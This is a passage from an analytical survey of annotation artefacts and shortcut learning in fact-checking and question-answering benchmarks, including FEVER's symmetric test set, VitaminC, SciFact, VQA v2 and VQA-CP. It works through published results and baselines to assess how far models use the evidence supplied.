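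The remaining 6% may include pairs like the one at the bottom left of the Williams table. The original evidence mentions neither Cuba nor Williams's age, so it hardly supports the claim that he moved from Cuba at 15. Under FEVER's rules, the label should arguably be "not enough info". A perfect reader would therefore score somewhat below 100% on this test.

### Accuracy on the new pairs

Schuster and colleagues tested three full-input models trained on FEVER. Two of them were ESIM, an inference model that Gururangan and colleagues had tested on SNLI, and NSMN, an extended version of ESIM.

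| Model | FEVER development set, supported and refuted claims (%) | Generated pairs (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | 23.1 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 27.9 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 24.9 |

The claim-only score of 50% is for all four pairs in a group, while the middle column covers only the generated pairs, so comparing the two doesn't show that the models hardly use the evidence. In the released data, the new pairs in each group are numbered 2, 3 and 4, so "generated" seems to mean all three, or 717 pairs in total, without the originals.

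Leaving out the original pair lowers the baseline to 1 out of 3, or 33%, for a model that goes only by the claim and labels the original pair correctly. Such a model gives the same answer when the original claim comes with the new evidence, where that answer is wrong. It also gives one answer to both pairs that contain the new claim, and exactly one of those is right. The three models score more than 20 points above this baseline.

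NSMN had every original pair right, so its score on the new pairs gives a rough limit on how much it relies on the claim alone. Suppose it follows the claim in a share k of the groups and reads the evidence perfectly in the rest. Its accuracy on the new pairs is then k/3 + (1 − k), and a score of 58.7% gives k = 62%. Any errors NSMN makes when reading the evidence would lower this estimate, so 62% is more of an upper limit. More of the original pairs were refuted than supported, so 379 of the 717 new pairs are supported. A model that always answered "supported" would therefore score 53%, and the models look worse against that baseline.

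Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop to biased wording in the training data that also appears in the development set but not in the new pairs. They rule out unfamiliar vocabulary as the cause because the new sentences use only words that occur in FEVER. The style of the new evidence may still be unfamiliar. In one sentence, Aristotle "missed the opportunity to join Plato's Academy", which is unusual wording for an encyclopedia biography.

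Memory could also cause the drop. Much of the new evidence is false. In one group, the original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the new evidence describes him as American. A model that remembers Roth's nationality may accept "English" and reject "American" regardless of the evidence. That model still fails to use the evidence, but not because of phrases such as "did not". *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) lists the symmetric pairs among attacks that confuse "models trained only on truthful data". That description fits the memory explanation at least as well as the one about wording.

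The Roth example also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. Neither claim contains a negation, so a model that relies on wording would probably accept both. It would be right about "American" with the false evidence and wrong about it with the true evidence. A model that relies on memory would do the reverse. Both would score 1 out of 3 on the new pairs, so overall accuracy, the only figure Schuster and colleagues give, cannot distinguish them. Separate scores for true and false evidence could, though not for every group. When the claims are that Magic Johnson did and did not play for the Lakers, memory and wording favour the same answers.

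Schuster and colleagues kept only original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, so that the drop would reflect the new pairs and not difficulties in the originals. A system that relies on give-away phrases is right more often when the phrase points to the correct label, so they probably kept more pairs with such phrases than a random sample would contain. The effect can't be very large, since NSMN labels 82% of the candidate pairs correctly. Even if none of the excluded 18% contained a give-away phrase, the share of pairs with one would rise only by a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22.

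### Re-weighting the training claims

A symmetric training set would remove the bias at its source, but Schuster and colleagues considered one too expensive to write. Instead, they gave some existing claims more weight. For example, if "did not" occurs mostly in refuted claims, the few supported claims that contain it should count for more.

Each training claim i receives an extra weight αᵢ, which is never negative, so the claim counts 1 + αᵢ times. The bias of a phrase w towards a label c is its weighted share of that label:

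b(w, c) = (sum of 1 + αᵢ over claims that contain w and have label c) / (sum of 1 + αᵢ over all claims that contain w)

With all extra weights at zero, this is simply p(c | w). The method then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ over w of [ max over c of b(w, c) ] + λ‖α‖

The maximum is the strength of each phrase's association with its most closely associated label. It is lowest, at one third, when the phrase is equally associated with all three labels. The term λ‖α‖ penalises large weights, which could otherwise let a few unusual claims dominate training.

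If a phrase occurs in ten claims, of which eight are refuted, one is supported and one is "not enough info", its largest bias is 0.8. An extra weight of 7 for each of the two exceptions would make the labels equal and reduce the bias to 0.33. An extra weight of 3 would reduce it to 8/(8 + 4 + 4), or 0.5. If λ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.49 for the larger weights and 0.21 for the smaller ones. The total of bias and penalty is then lowest for the smaller weights, at 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the larger weights and 0.80 for no extra weight. The real problem is harder because each claim contains several phrases, and changing a claim's weight affects all of them.

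The weights depend only on the claims and labels, so they can be calculated before training. The model then trains as usual, except that each example's loss is multiplied by 1 + αᵢ. In FEVER, re-weighting reduced the share of claims containing "did not" that are labelled "refuted" from 0.83 to 0.35, and the share for "yet to" from 0.90 to 0.33.

Re-weighting raised BERT's accuracy on the generated pairs from 58.3% to 61.6%, and ESIM's from 55.9% to 59.3%. On the ordinary development set, BERT fell from 86.2% to 84.6% and ESIM from 80.8% to 76.0%. Schuster and colleagues attribute these drops to bias in the development set, which a re-weighted model can no longer exploit.

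For BERT, at least, the drop in development score may not be real. Schuster, Shah and colleagues report averages over five training runs with different random seeds in *Symmetric evaluation set based on the FEVER (fact verification) dataset*, the online repository for their data and code. The score on the generated pairs rose from 57.5% to 61.6%, while the development score barely changed (85.9% and 86.0%). The standard deviations on the generated pairs were 1.6 and 1.2 points, so the gain of about 4 points is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

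Re-weighting removes almost all of the measured bias, but the gain is small. BERT still scores 24 points lower on the generated pairs than on the development set, compared with 28 points lower before re-weighting. If give-away phrases alone had caused the original drop, more of it would probably have disappeared. BERT may still use cues that the weights don't cover, or remembered facts and odd evidence sentences may account for a good part of the drop. BERT may also have stopped relying on the phrases without getting any better at comparing two sentences.

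### Later results on the symmetric set

Other groups have since raised the scores on the generated pairs. For example, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points over plain BERT with a method called product of experts.

Results from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the test set has two versions. The later one has 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs. Both numbers are multiples of four, which suggests that this version includes the original pairs, and those are easier for a model trained on FEVER. Thorne and Vlachos report 74.8% for ordinary BERT on the 712 test pairs, far above the 57.5% on the earlier generated pairs. Including the originals can't explain the whole difference, because even if BERT got every original right, its average over three generated pairs and one original would be (3 × 57.5 + 100)/4, or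 about 68%. The added cases are probably easier as well, or the two BERT models were trained differently.

Thorne and Vlachos also trained their models further on the 708 development pairs. BERT's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, and RoBERTa's from 78.3% to 91.0%. A few hundred examples were therefore enough to teach a model to follow evidence, even when the evidence is false. Ordinary FEVER training seems to have done little to teach this. After the extra training, BERT's accuracy on FEVER itself fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the symmetric pairs have no "not enough info" label.

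If the problem comes from FEVER's training claims, a model not trained on them should do better on the symmetric set. Yuan and Vlachos (2023), in *Zero-Shot Fact-Checking with Semantic Triples and Knowledge Graphs*, tested a large RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI but not on FEVER. Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, gave several models only 32 FEVER claims, too few to learn much about annotators' habits.

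| Model | Training on FEVER | Accuracy on symmetric set (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVERS, a leading FEVER system | full | 75.9 | Yuan and Vlachos |
| RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI | none | 78.9 | Yuan and Vlachos |
| RoBERTa-base trained on MultiNLI | none | 51.7 | Yuan and Vlachos |
| DeBERTa | 32 claims | 52.3 | Aly and colleagues |
| DeBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 32 claims | 83.1 | Aly and colleagues |

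The large RoBERTa model beats BEVERS by 3 points here, although on ordinary FEVER, where the systems also have to retrieve the evidence, it scores 58.1% and BEVERS 80.2%. This supports the view that some of a FEVER-trained system's advantage is specific to FEVER. It also counts against memory as the main cause of the drop, since RoBERTa learned from Wikipedia too and still follows the evidence in most cases. The comparison is not clean, because the two systems differ in more than their training data. Avoiding FEVER is also not enough by itself, as the smaller RoBERTa model is close to chance. DeBERTa's 31-point gain from SNLI and MultiNLI suggests that a model needs practice in comparing two sentences, and can get it even from datasets with biased hypotheses. (Aly and colleagues' own system, which builds a proof for each verdict, reached 85.8%.)

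Nobody seems to have published a score on the symmetric set for a language model from 2025 or 2026. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, from 2024, used the set only to design its prompts. Remembered facts are likely to matter more for recent models than they did for BERT. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) found in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* that Llama 3.1 gave a verdict from memory alone on about half the claims in newer fact-checking data. A low score on the symmetric set could then mean that a model answered from memory instead of using the evidence supplied, such as a false sentence about Tim Roth. A high score would be hard to interpret too, because the pairs and their labels have been online for years and may be in the model's training data.

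## Fact-checking datasets after FEVER

FEVER's give-away phrases came from annotators who had to invent false claims. Several later datasets instead use claims that people made for their own reasons. Two of these datasets come with a majority baseline, and claim-only models beat it on both, narrowly on one and clearly on the other. This suggests that invented claims are not the only source of claim-only bias.

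### Claims from search queries and fact-checking sites

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) built its dataset from yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned each question into a statement, keeping as many of its words as possible, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Other workers then judged whether each section of a Wikipedia article supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. The dataset, now called AmbiFC, has about 10,900 claims.

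Other datasets take their claims from professional fact-checkers. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) contains 31,189 claims in 25 languages, with seven labels that include "true", "partly true" and "false". Its evidence is the text snippets from the top five Google results, with the claim as the search query. MultiFC also uses search snippets, for claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Liar-Plus pairs claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, with text from the site's article about each claim. Thorne and Vlachos trained RoBERTa on MultiFC and Liar-Plus, with and without the text that accompanies each claim.

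| Dataset | Measure | Majority baseline | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiFC, supported or refuted | accuracy (%) | 68.6 | 71.7 | not reported |
| AmbiFC, three labels | accuracy (%) | 60.5 | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| X-Fact, same websites as in training | macro F1 | 6.9 | 38.2 | 38.9 |
| X-Fact, new websites | macro F1 | 10.6 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| X-Fact, new languages | macro F1 | 7.6 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
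| Liar-Plus | accuracy (%) | not reported | 28.7 | 20.5 |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | accuracy (%) | not reported | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| MultiFC | accuracy (%) | not reported | 46.0 | 44.8 |

AmbiFC has the least bias. With two labels, the claim-only model closes about a tenth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score (3.1 of 31.4 points), compared with 58% on the two-label version of FEVER. The phrases in AmbiFC's claims also predict the label poorly. "There is" occurs in about 10% of the examples and leans towards "supported", but its reported entropy of 0.86 bits corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28, hardly more lopsided than the dataset as a whole. Stronger cues such as "has never" together account for less than 2% of the data.

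The three-label result is less informative, because the design limits what a claim-only model can do. The baselines match the shares of labels among the article sections in the development set, so each test item seems to be a claim with one section. A claim-only model has to give the same answer for every section, and it can't know which ones are neutral. The two-label test has less of this problem, since only 15% of claims have both supporting and refuting sections. (A claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is one of them, being true of the UK and false of the US.)

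X-Fact shows a much larger effect, although the choice of measure exaggerates it. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the seven labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A baseline that always answers "false" scores zero on six labels and 2p/(1 + p) on the seventh, where p is the share of false claims. Its macro F1 of 6.9 implies that p, which is also its accuracy, is about 32%. The claim-only model's 31-point lead would probably be smaller if measured by accuracy.

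Most of that lead disappears on claims from other websites, where the claim-only score falls from 38.2 to 16.2. The model must have learned many patterns specific to particular sites, such as which topics a site tends to rate as false. This is still claim-only bias, but it comes from which claims each site chooses to check and how it rates them.

Gupta and Srikumar also remark that the claim-only model slightly outperforms the evidence model on the new languages. This holds only when both models receive extra details, such as the name of the website and of the person who made the claim. The claim-only model then scores 16.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the evidence model scores 16.0, so I would call it a tie. More tellingly, replacing the snippets with random ones lowered the evidence model's score on the familiar websites by only 1.4 points. This may be because the snippets contain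 too little information. In a sample of 100 Hindi claims, only 45% of the snippets had enough information to settle the claim, compared with 83% of the full web pages.

RoBERTa did worse on Liar-Plus and MultiFC when given the second text, dropping 8 points on Liar-Plus. An ideal reader could ignore unhelpful text, so the drop suggests that something went wrong in training. Thorne and Vlachos's explanation is that the second sentence in these datasets is not really evidence. But Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, count Liar-Plus's evidence as sufficient because it comes from the finished fact-check.

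These scores also don't measure the size of the bias. Thorne and Vlachos say that a claim-only model should score 33% if claims carry no information about labels, but this holds only for three equally common labels. PolitiFact uses six ratings, and a score of 72.6% on the true-or-false version could be close to the majority-class baseline if one label is much more common. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the bias in these two datasets reflects political viewpoints, whereas the bias in FEVER reflects annotators' habits.

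### Evidence that repeats the verdict

In datasets of real claims, the evidence can be a source of bias too. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that on political fact-checking datasets the evidence alone usually gave the best results, and that adding the claim barely changed performance or made it worse. This is as suspicious as success from the claim alone, because the same text can support one claim and refute another. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), a follow-up with the same main title, concludes that models pick up features of the evidence that are typical of fake news, rather than checking whether the evidence entails the claim.

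Glockner and colleagues found that the evidence snippets in MultiFC often contain the verdict, because the dataset's builders searched the web after the fact-checks had come out. For example, a snippet for the claim that Google Earth found a woman stranded on a desert island includes the words "The story is a hoax". Using telltale phrases and web addresses, Glockner and colleagues flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of MultiFC's misinformation claims. When they checked by hand, 97 of 100 flagged claims had a leak, as did 32 of 100 unflagged ones, so the true share is closer to 77%.

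They then trained BERT on claims from PolitiFact and from Snopes, another fact-checking site, and scored the claims with and without flagged leaks separately:

| Accuracy (%) | Snippets only | Claim and snippets |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, leaked | 59.2 | 59.3 |
| PolitiFact, not leaked | 23.0 | 25.9 |
| Snopes, leaked | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Snopes, not leaked | 53.7 | 57.2 |

On PolitiFact, BERT loses more than half its accuracy when the verdict is missing from the snippets. If the snippets do contain the verdict, also giving BERT the claim barely improves its accuracy. The Snopes figures are harder to interpret because most Snopes claims are false, so a model can do fairly well by always answering "false".

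Better searching would not necessarily fix this. Glockner and colleagues discuss a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers investigated it, no reliable source had any reason to state that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Glockner and colleagues studied the fact-checks of 75 false claims and found that only 20 of the claims had been refuted with evidence that directly contradicted them. In most other cases, fact-checkers showed that the person making the claim had relied on a bad source or misread a good one. A model that receives only the claim and some search results may therefore have no evidence to compare the claim with, and can use only the claim's wording or a leaked verdict.

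### VitaminC: the same claim with edited evidence

Another approach is to control how claims and evidence are paired. Schuster and two colleagues released VitaminC in 2021, with about 489,000 examples based on Wikipedia's revision history. As Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, the builders took sentences in which an editor had changed a fact, and annotators wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes.

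One VitaminC claim is that the band Westlife made over 23.5 million sales in the UK. The evidence supports the claim, giving a total of more than 24 million. If an earlier version of the evidence sentence had said 23 million, it would have refuted the same claim, so a model has to use the number in the evidence to label both pairs correctly.

VitaminC takes both versions of its evidence from Wikipedia. If every claim is paired once with a version that supports it and once with a version that refutes it, no claim-only model can score above 50%, even if it has memorized the current Westlife article. The symmetric test set has the same limit, but Schuster and colleagues had to invent its new evidence, and it is far too small to train a model from scratch.

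A claim's subject or phrasing might still indicate whether its edit added a fact or changed one. When an edit adds a fact, the claim is labelled "not enough info" against the older version. A claim-only model could use such clues to rule out labels that never apply to the claim, but it still could not get beyond 50%.

VitaminC also weakens a shortcut that claim-only tests cannot detect, which is word overlap between the claim and the evidence. In FEVER, supported claims share 69% of their words with the evidence, compared with 59% for refuted claims and 54% for "not enough info". A model could use this difference to predict labels without understanding either text. VitaminC's annotators were told to avoid reusing words from the evidence. According to Atanasova and colleagues, the VitaminC paper reports a 10% gain in accuracy on adversarial tests for models trained on the dataset.

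### Verdicts on incomplete evidence

Atanasova and colleagues tested whether models can detect when the evidence lacks a fact needed to judge a claim. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on FEVER, on VitaminC and on HoVer, whose claims require facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. Then they deleted a phrase or sentence from the evidence and asked people whether the rest was still enough to judge the claim.

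One claim was that Céline Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records. The shortened evidence gave only the release date, but BERT still answered "supported". People found the shortened evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models treated it as sufficient.

To test whether the models relied on the claim alone, Atanasova and colleagues gave them the same claims without evidence. Of the models trained on HoVer, BERT still treated the information as sufficient for 36% of the claims, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. The figures were below 4% for FEVER and VitaminC.

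The low figure for FEVER is compatible with the 61.7% that BERT scored from FEVER's claims alone, because the two tests measure different things. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT to label claims without evidence, whereas Atanasova and colleagues trained their models with evidence and then removed it. A model can learn that a missing text means "not enough info" and still rely on the claim's wording whenever some text is present. The link between missing text and missing information is harder to learn from HoVer, which gives refuted claims and claims with too little information the same label, "not supported". A model that rejected a HoVer claim purely because of its wording would have passed the test, so 36% may be an underestimate.

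To improve the models, Atanasova and colleagues used the deletions as training material. For each claim they made three variants of the evidence:

- The original evidence plus an irrelevant sentence that shares words with the claim. This is still sufficient.
- The original evidence with a phrase or sentence removed, if two other models agreed that it was no longer sufficient.
- The irrelevant sentence on its own, which is not sufficient.

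One method, contrastive learning, adds a training term that makes the model's internal representation of the original evidence more similar to that of the sufficient variant and less similar to those of the other variants. A simpler method adds the variants to the training data with the appropriate labels. After training with either method, the models gave a verdict from the claim alone in fewer than 1% of cases. On the shortened evidence, BERT's macro F1 for HoVer rose from 58 to 75 with either method, and its score on HoVer's ordinary test set rose by about one point.

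The fall from 36% to under 1% is probably less impressive than it looks, because the new training examples taught the models to withhold a verdict when the text was useless, and an empty field is an easy case of that. The gain on shortened evidence supports the method better, since the models had to recognize that a particular detail was missing, though a score of 75 means they often failed to. Some errors had another source. Given "The Times is a website" and no evidence, RoBERTa answered "refuted" before and after the extra training, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to knowledge from earlier training.

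### An empty field in SciFact

Learning that missing text means "not enough info" is harmless if a dataset also has examples where the text is present but inconclusive. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned four fairly small models on 1,008 training examples from SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 expert-written biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts. All 243 examples labelled "not enough information" had an empty evidence field and none of the other 765 did, so the models saw no examples with inconclusive text.

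Kumar then tested the models on HealthVer, a set of health claims in which the label "not enough information" means that the evidence is relevant but doesn't settle the question. For example, the claim that vitamin C prevents the common cold is paired with a statement that the findings are inconclusive.

| Model fine-tuned on SciFact | F1 for "not enough information", SciFact | Same label, HealthVer |
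|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 100 | 0.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 100 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 27.5 |

BioLinkBERT correctly labeled one of HealthVer's 727 inconclusive examples. It labeled 647 as supported and 79 as refuted. It nearly always chose one of these two labels when the evidence field contained any text.

A claim-only test would not have revealed this, because the shortcut is in the evidence field, which such a test removes. Even if the claims were perfectly balanced in their wording, a rule could predict "not enough information" when the field is empty and "supported" otherwise. On SciFact's training data, this rule is right for 243 + 492 of the 1,008 examples, or 73%, against a majority baseline of 49%. It uses neither the claim nor the text of the evidence. An evidence-only model would quickly learn the rule, and swapping evidence between claims would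 also expose it.

The shortcut also changes which model scores best. Kumar reports that Mistral-7B beats OpenAI's GPT-4o on SciFact, with a macro F1 of 88.4 against 85.6. GPT-4o had no fine-tuning, so it could not learn what an empty field meant. GPT-4o leads by 87.3 to 82.6 when only the scores for "supported" and "refuted" are averaged.

Kumar calls this an artefact of SciFact, but it comes at least as much from how Kumar prepared the data. Kumar gave the models only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and claims without enough information have no such sentences. According to Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, the SciFact team sampled neutral sentences for these claims when training their own system. Thorne and Vlachos did much the same for FEVER.

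The discovery undermines one of Kumar's conclusions. For the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", GPT-4o answered "refuted" based on prior knowledge of the drugs, whereas the fine-tuned Mistral-7B withheld a verdict. Kumar takes this as a sign that fine-tuning teaches models to "attend to evidence rather than prior knowledge". But the evidence field for this claim was empty, and every training example with an empty field had the same label, so Mistral-7B would probably have given the same answer for any claim without evidence. It had learned to detect whether there was any evidence, but its score of 20.1 on HealthVer suggests that it had learned little about judging whether the evidence was enough.

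Kumar also trained models on HealthVer and tested them on SciFact, where Mistral-7B scored 74.3 on the same label. Kumar sees this as proof that sound training data leads to reasoning that transfers. This result is weaker evidence than the collapse in the other direction, because a model needs hardly any reasoning to recognise that an empty field contains too little information.

### Verdicts without documents

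GPT-4o's answer about statins was correct, though it had no evidence. Large language models often answer this way. Bakke and Heggelund gave 500 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, without any documents, to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It answered "refuted" for 133, "supported" for 99 and "conflicting evidence" for 33. For the other 235, it answered that there was not enough evidence.

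Llama 3.1 was prompted to judge the claims from its own knowledge, so these figures don't show that it ignores evidence. When the same model received documents from a retrieval system, it answered "not enough evidence" for only 12 claims. Bakke and Heggelund cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 declined to give a verdict on only 1 to 8% of claims, so the share of claims left without a verdict depends partly on how cautious a model is. The figures therefore don't show how much knowledge the model has either.

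Bakke and Heggelund don't report how many of the verdicts without documents were correct, but they do compare them with the verdicts that used documents. The two agreed on 81% of the claims that Llama 3.1 had refuted from memory. The system with documents refuted 67% of all claims, so picking claims at random would have given about 67% agreement. For "supported", the overall figures imply agreement on 38 of 99 claims, or 38%, where random picks would give 28%. The verdicts from memory evidently contain some information about the claims, but not much.

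Such a verdict should count as knowledge only if it depends on the facts. A model that rejects "Statins increase blood cholesterol" should accept "Statins lower blood cholesterol". If it rejects both, it may be reacting to the topic or tone, or to how often claims of that sort are false. That frequency could be a useful cue for claims from fact-checking sites, since Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were true or mostly true. Bakke and Heggelund's experiment did not include pairs of opposite claims, so its verdicts could reflect either knowledge or bias.

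Another of their experiments suggests at least some bias. They asked Llama 3.1 to write short passages supporting each claim and, separately, passages against it. It refused at least once to write in support of 94 of the 500 claims, including "5G causes COVID-19", but refused to write against only 2. Safety training is a likelier cause than the model's knowledge that a claim is false, since that knowledge doesn't prevent it from writing a supportive passage. But the refusals had little effect on the final verdicts. When the system used the supportive passages to search for documents, the share of refuted claims fell by only 4 percentage points.

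A model's prior knowledge is nearly as much of a problem in a benchmark as bias, because it can let the model classify a claim without using the evidence. In actual fact-checking, that knowledge is useful until the facts change, as they did when Simona Halep won Wimbledon.

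## Question answering without the passage, the image or the question

Researchers can remove more parts from a question-answering example than from a fact-checking one. Many datasets supply a list of possible answers along with the question and the passage or image, and each of these can reveal the answer.

### Reading comprehension in 2018

Kaushik and Lipton ran question-only and passage-only models on five reading-comprehension datasets. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book. The question is the next sentence with one word missing, and the model picks the word from ten candidates. The 20 bAbI tasks use short stories that a program generates from templates with a vocabulary of 150 words. In CNN and Who-did-What, the model fills in a name missing from a sentence about a news story, and in SQuAD it marks the answer in a Wikipedia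 passage.

| Dataset (model) | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, verbs (memory network) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, prepositions (memory network) | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CBT, names (memory network) | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| CBT, names (Gated Attention Reader) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| bAbI, task 13 (memory network) | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| bAbI, task 18 (memory network) | 93 | 91 | 53 |
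| bAbI, task 20 (memory network) | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Who-did-What (Gated Attention Reader) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (Gated Attention Reader) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD, exact matches (QANet) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

On CBT's verbs and prepositions, the model did slightly better without the passage. This is unsurprising, since a reader who sees "She put the book ___ the table" hardly needs the previous 20 sentences to choose "on". The passage-only model got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks and matched the full-input model on tasks 13 and 20.

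A small gap between the two scores can also mean that the full-input model is weak. On CBT's names, the memory network gains only 6 points from the passage, while the Gated Attention Reader, a stronger model, gains 24. Kaushik and Lipton didn't run the stronger model on verbs and prepositions, where it might also have gained from the passage.

In "How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?", Kaushik and Lipton praise SQuAD as unusually well designed, but its question-only score of 0.6% probably makes it look better than it is. The model they tested, QANet, has to select its answer from a passage, so they gave it random words with the answers to several questions scattered among them. A model that spotted those answers and chose a date for a "when" question would have scored far higher. QANet apparently couldn't find the answers among the random words, however much the question revealed.

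### Two images for every question

In visual question answering, the evidence is an image. The original VQA dataset has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs, and the first few words of a question often predict the answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, report that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scores 87%. The question writers could see the photographs, so they tended to ask about an object, such as a clock tower, only when it was there.

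Solving this requires varying the answers to each question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the dataset is not enough, because "Is there a clock" could still go with "yes" 98% of the time if other questions went with "no". Goyal and colleagues therefore looked for a second image that would change the answer to the same question. A worker saw the question, its current answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the original, then picked one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to show a woman. Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became the correct one.

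The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images. It uses the same idea as the symmetric test set for FEVER, but on a scale large enough for training. The balance is incomplete, though, because workers could not find a suitable image for 22% of the questions, for instance when none of the 24 images showed a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the second image had the same answer as the first.

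These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a question-only model could do. About 479,000 of the 614,000 questions received a second image, for a total of 1,093,000 pairs. A question-only model gives the same answer for both images, so it gets at most one of them right unless their answers agree. Its best possible score is therefore about (614,000 + 0.09 × 479,000)/1,093,000, or 60%, ignoring partial credit for answers that only some workers gave. Real question-only models are well below that:

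| Accuracy (%) | Original VQA | Trained on original, tested on v2 | Trained and tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 27.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

Goyal and colleagues tested models on v2 after training them on the original data, and MCB lost almost as many points as the question-only model. Training on v2 restored most of MCB's loss but little of the question-only model's. MCB's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16, which suggests that training on the new data made it use the image more. But the question-only model still scored 43%, which is high for a model that sees no images.

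### Changing the answer frequencies

VQA v2 reduces the link between question and answer, while VQA-CP (short for "changing priors") keeps the link in the training data but makes it misleading at test time. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, grouped VQA's questions by their opening words and answer, then put each whole group into either the training or the test set. For example, "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" were in a different group from those with the answer "black". In the version made from the original VQA data, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set but "skiing" in the test set.

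Agrawal and colleagues chose the groups so that about 95% of the test answers also occur among the training set's 1,000 most common answers. A model that recognises black objects should therefore be able to answer "black", even if most objects in its training questions about colour were white.

| Accuracy (%) | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.1 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
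| Question only | 43.0 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| Stacked Attention Network | 52.0 | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| Neural Module Network | 51.6 | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| MCB | 59.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

All the models do much worse, and the two in the middle swap places. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on answer frequencies instead of grounding their answers in the image. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested later transformer models, several of them pretrained on large sets of images and text, and found that their performance also dropped by at least 22% between VQA v2 and VQA-CP.

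The yes/no scores in the last column are a reason to interpret VQA-CP results cautiously. MCB gets only 41% of these questions right, while guessing would get about half. Its training has pushed it towards the wrong answers, so its score understates how well it uses the image. VQA-CP could also overstate how well another model uses the image, because a method that favoured answers that were rare in training would score higher without using the images any better.

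### Recent models without the passage

Like FEVER's claims, questions about Wikipedia passages may be answerable from memory. Before studying edited passages in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) checked for this so that they could discard questions a model could answer without the passage. They used OLMo models, whose training data is public. The figures below cover only questions whose Wikipedia passages had edited versions suitable for the study.

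| Correct without the passage (%) | OLMo 7B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ | 36.4 | 48.7 | 61.4 | 45.9 |

The scores on the two versions of SQuAD differ by a factor of ten, although both use the same Wikipedia articles. The difference almost certainly comes from the instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the model could not answer, which is a sensible reply when the passage is missing. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer, so this reply is always wrong. SQuAD 2.0 added questions that the passage doesn't answer, which make up about half of its development set, so a model that always replies "unanswerable" would get about half the set right. This would also explain why the four models score within 5 points of each other on SQuAD 2.0.

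BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so random guessing would score 50%. Always answering "yes" would score about 62% on the full development set, slightly more than OLMo-2 13B's 61.4%, so that score is not evidence that the model could answer the questions. The other three models score below 50%, probably because they sometimes replied "unanswerable", which is never correct in BoolQ.

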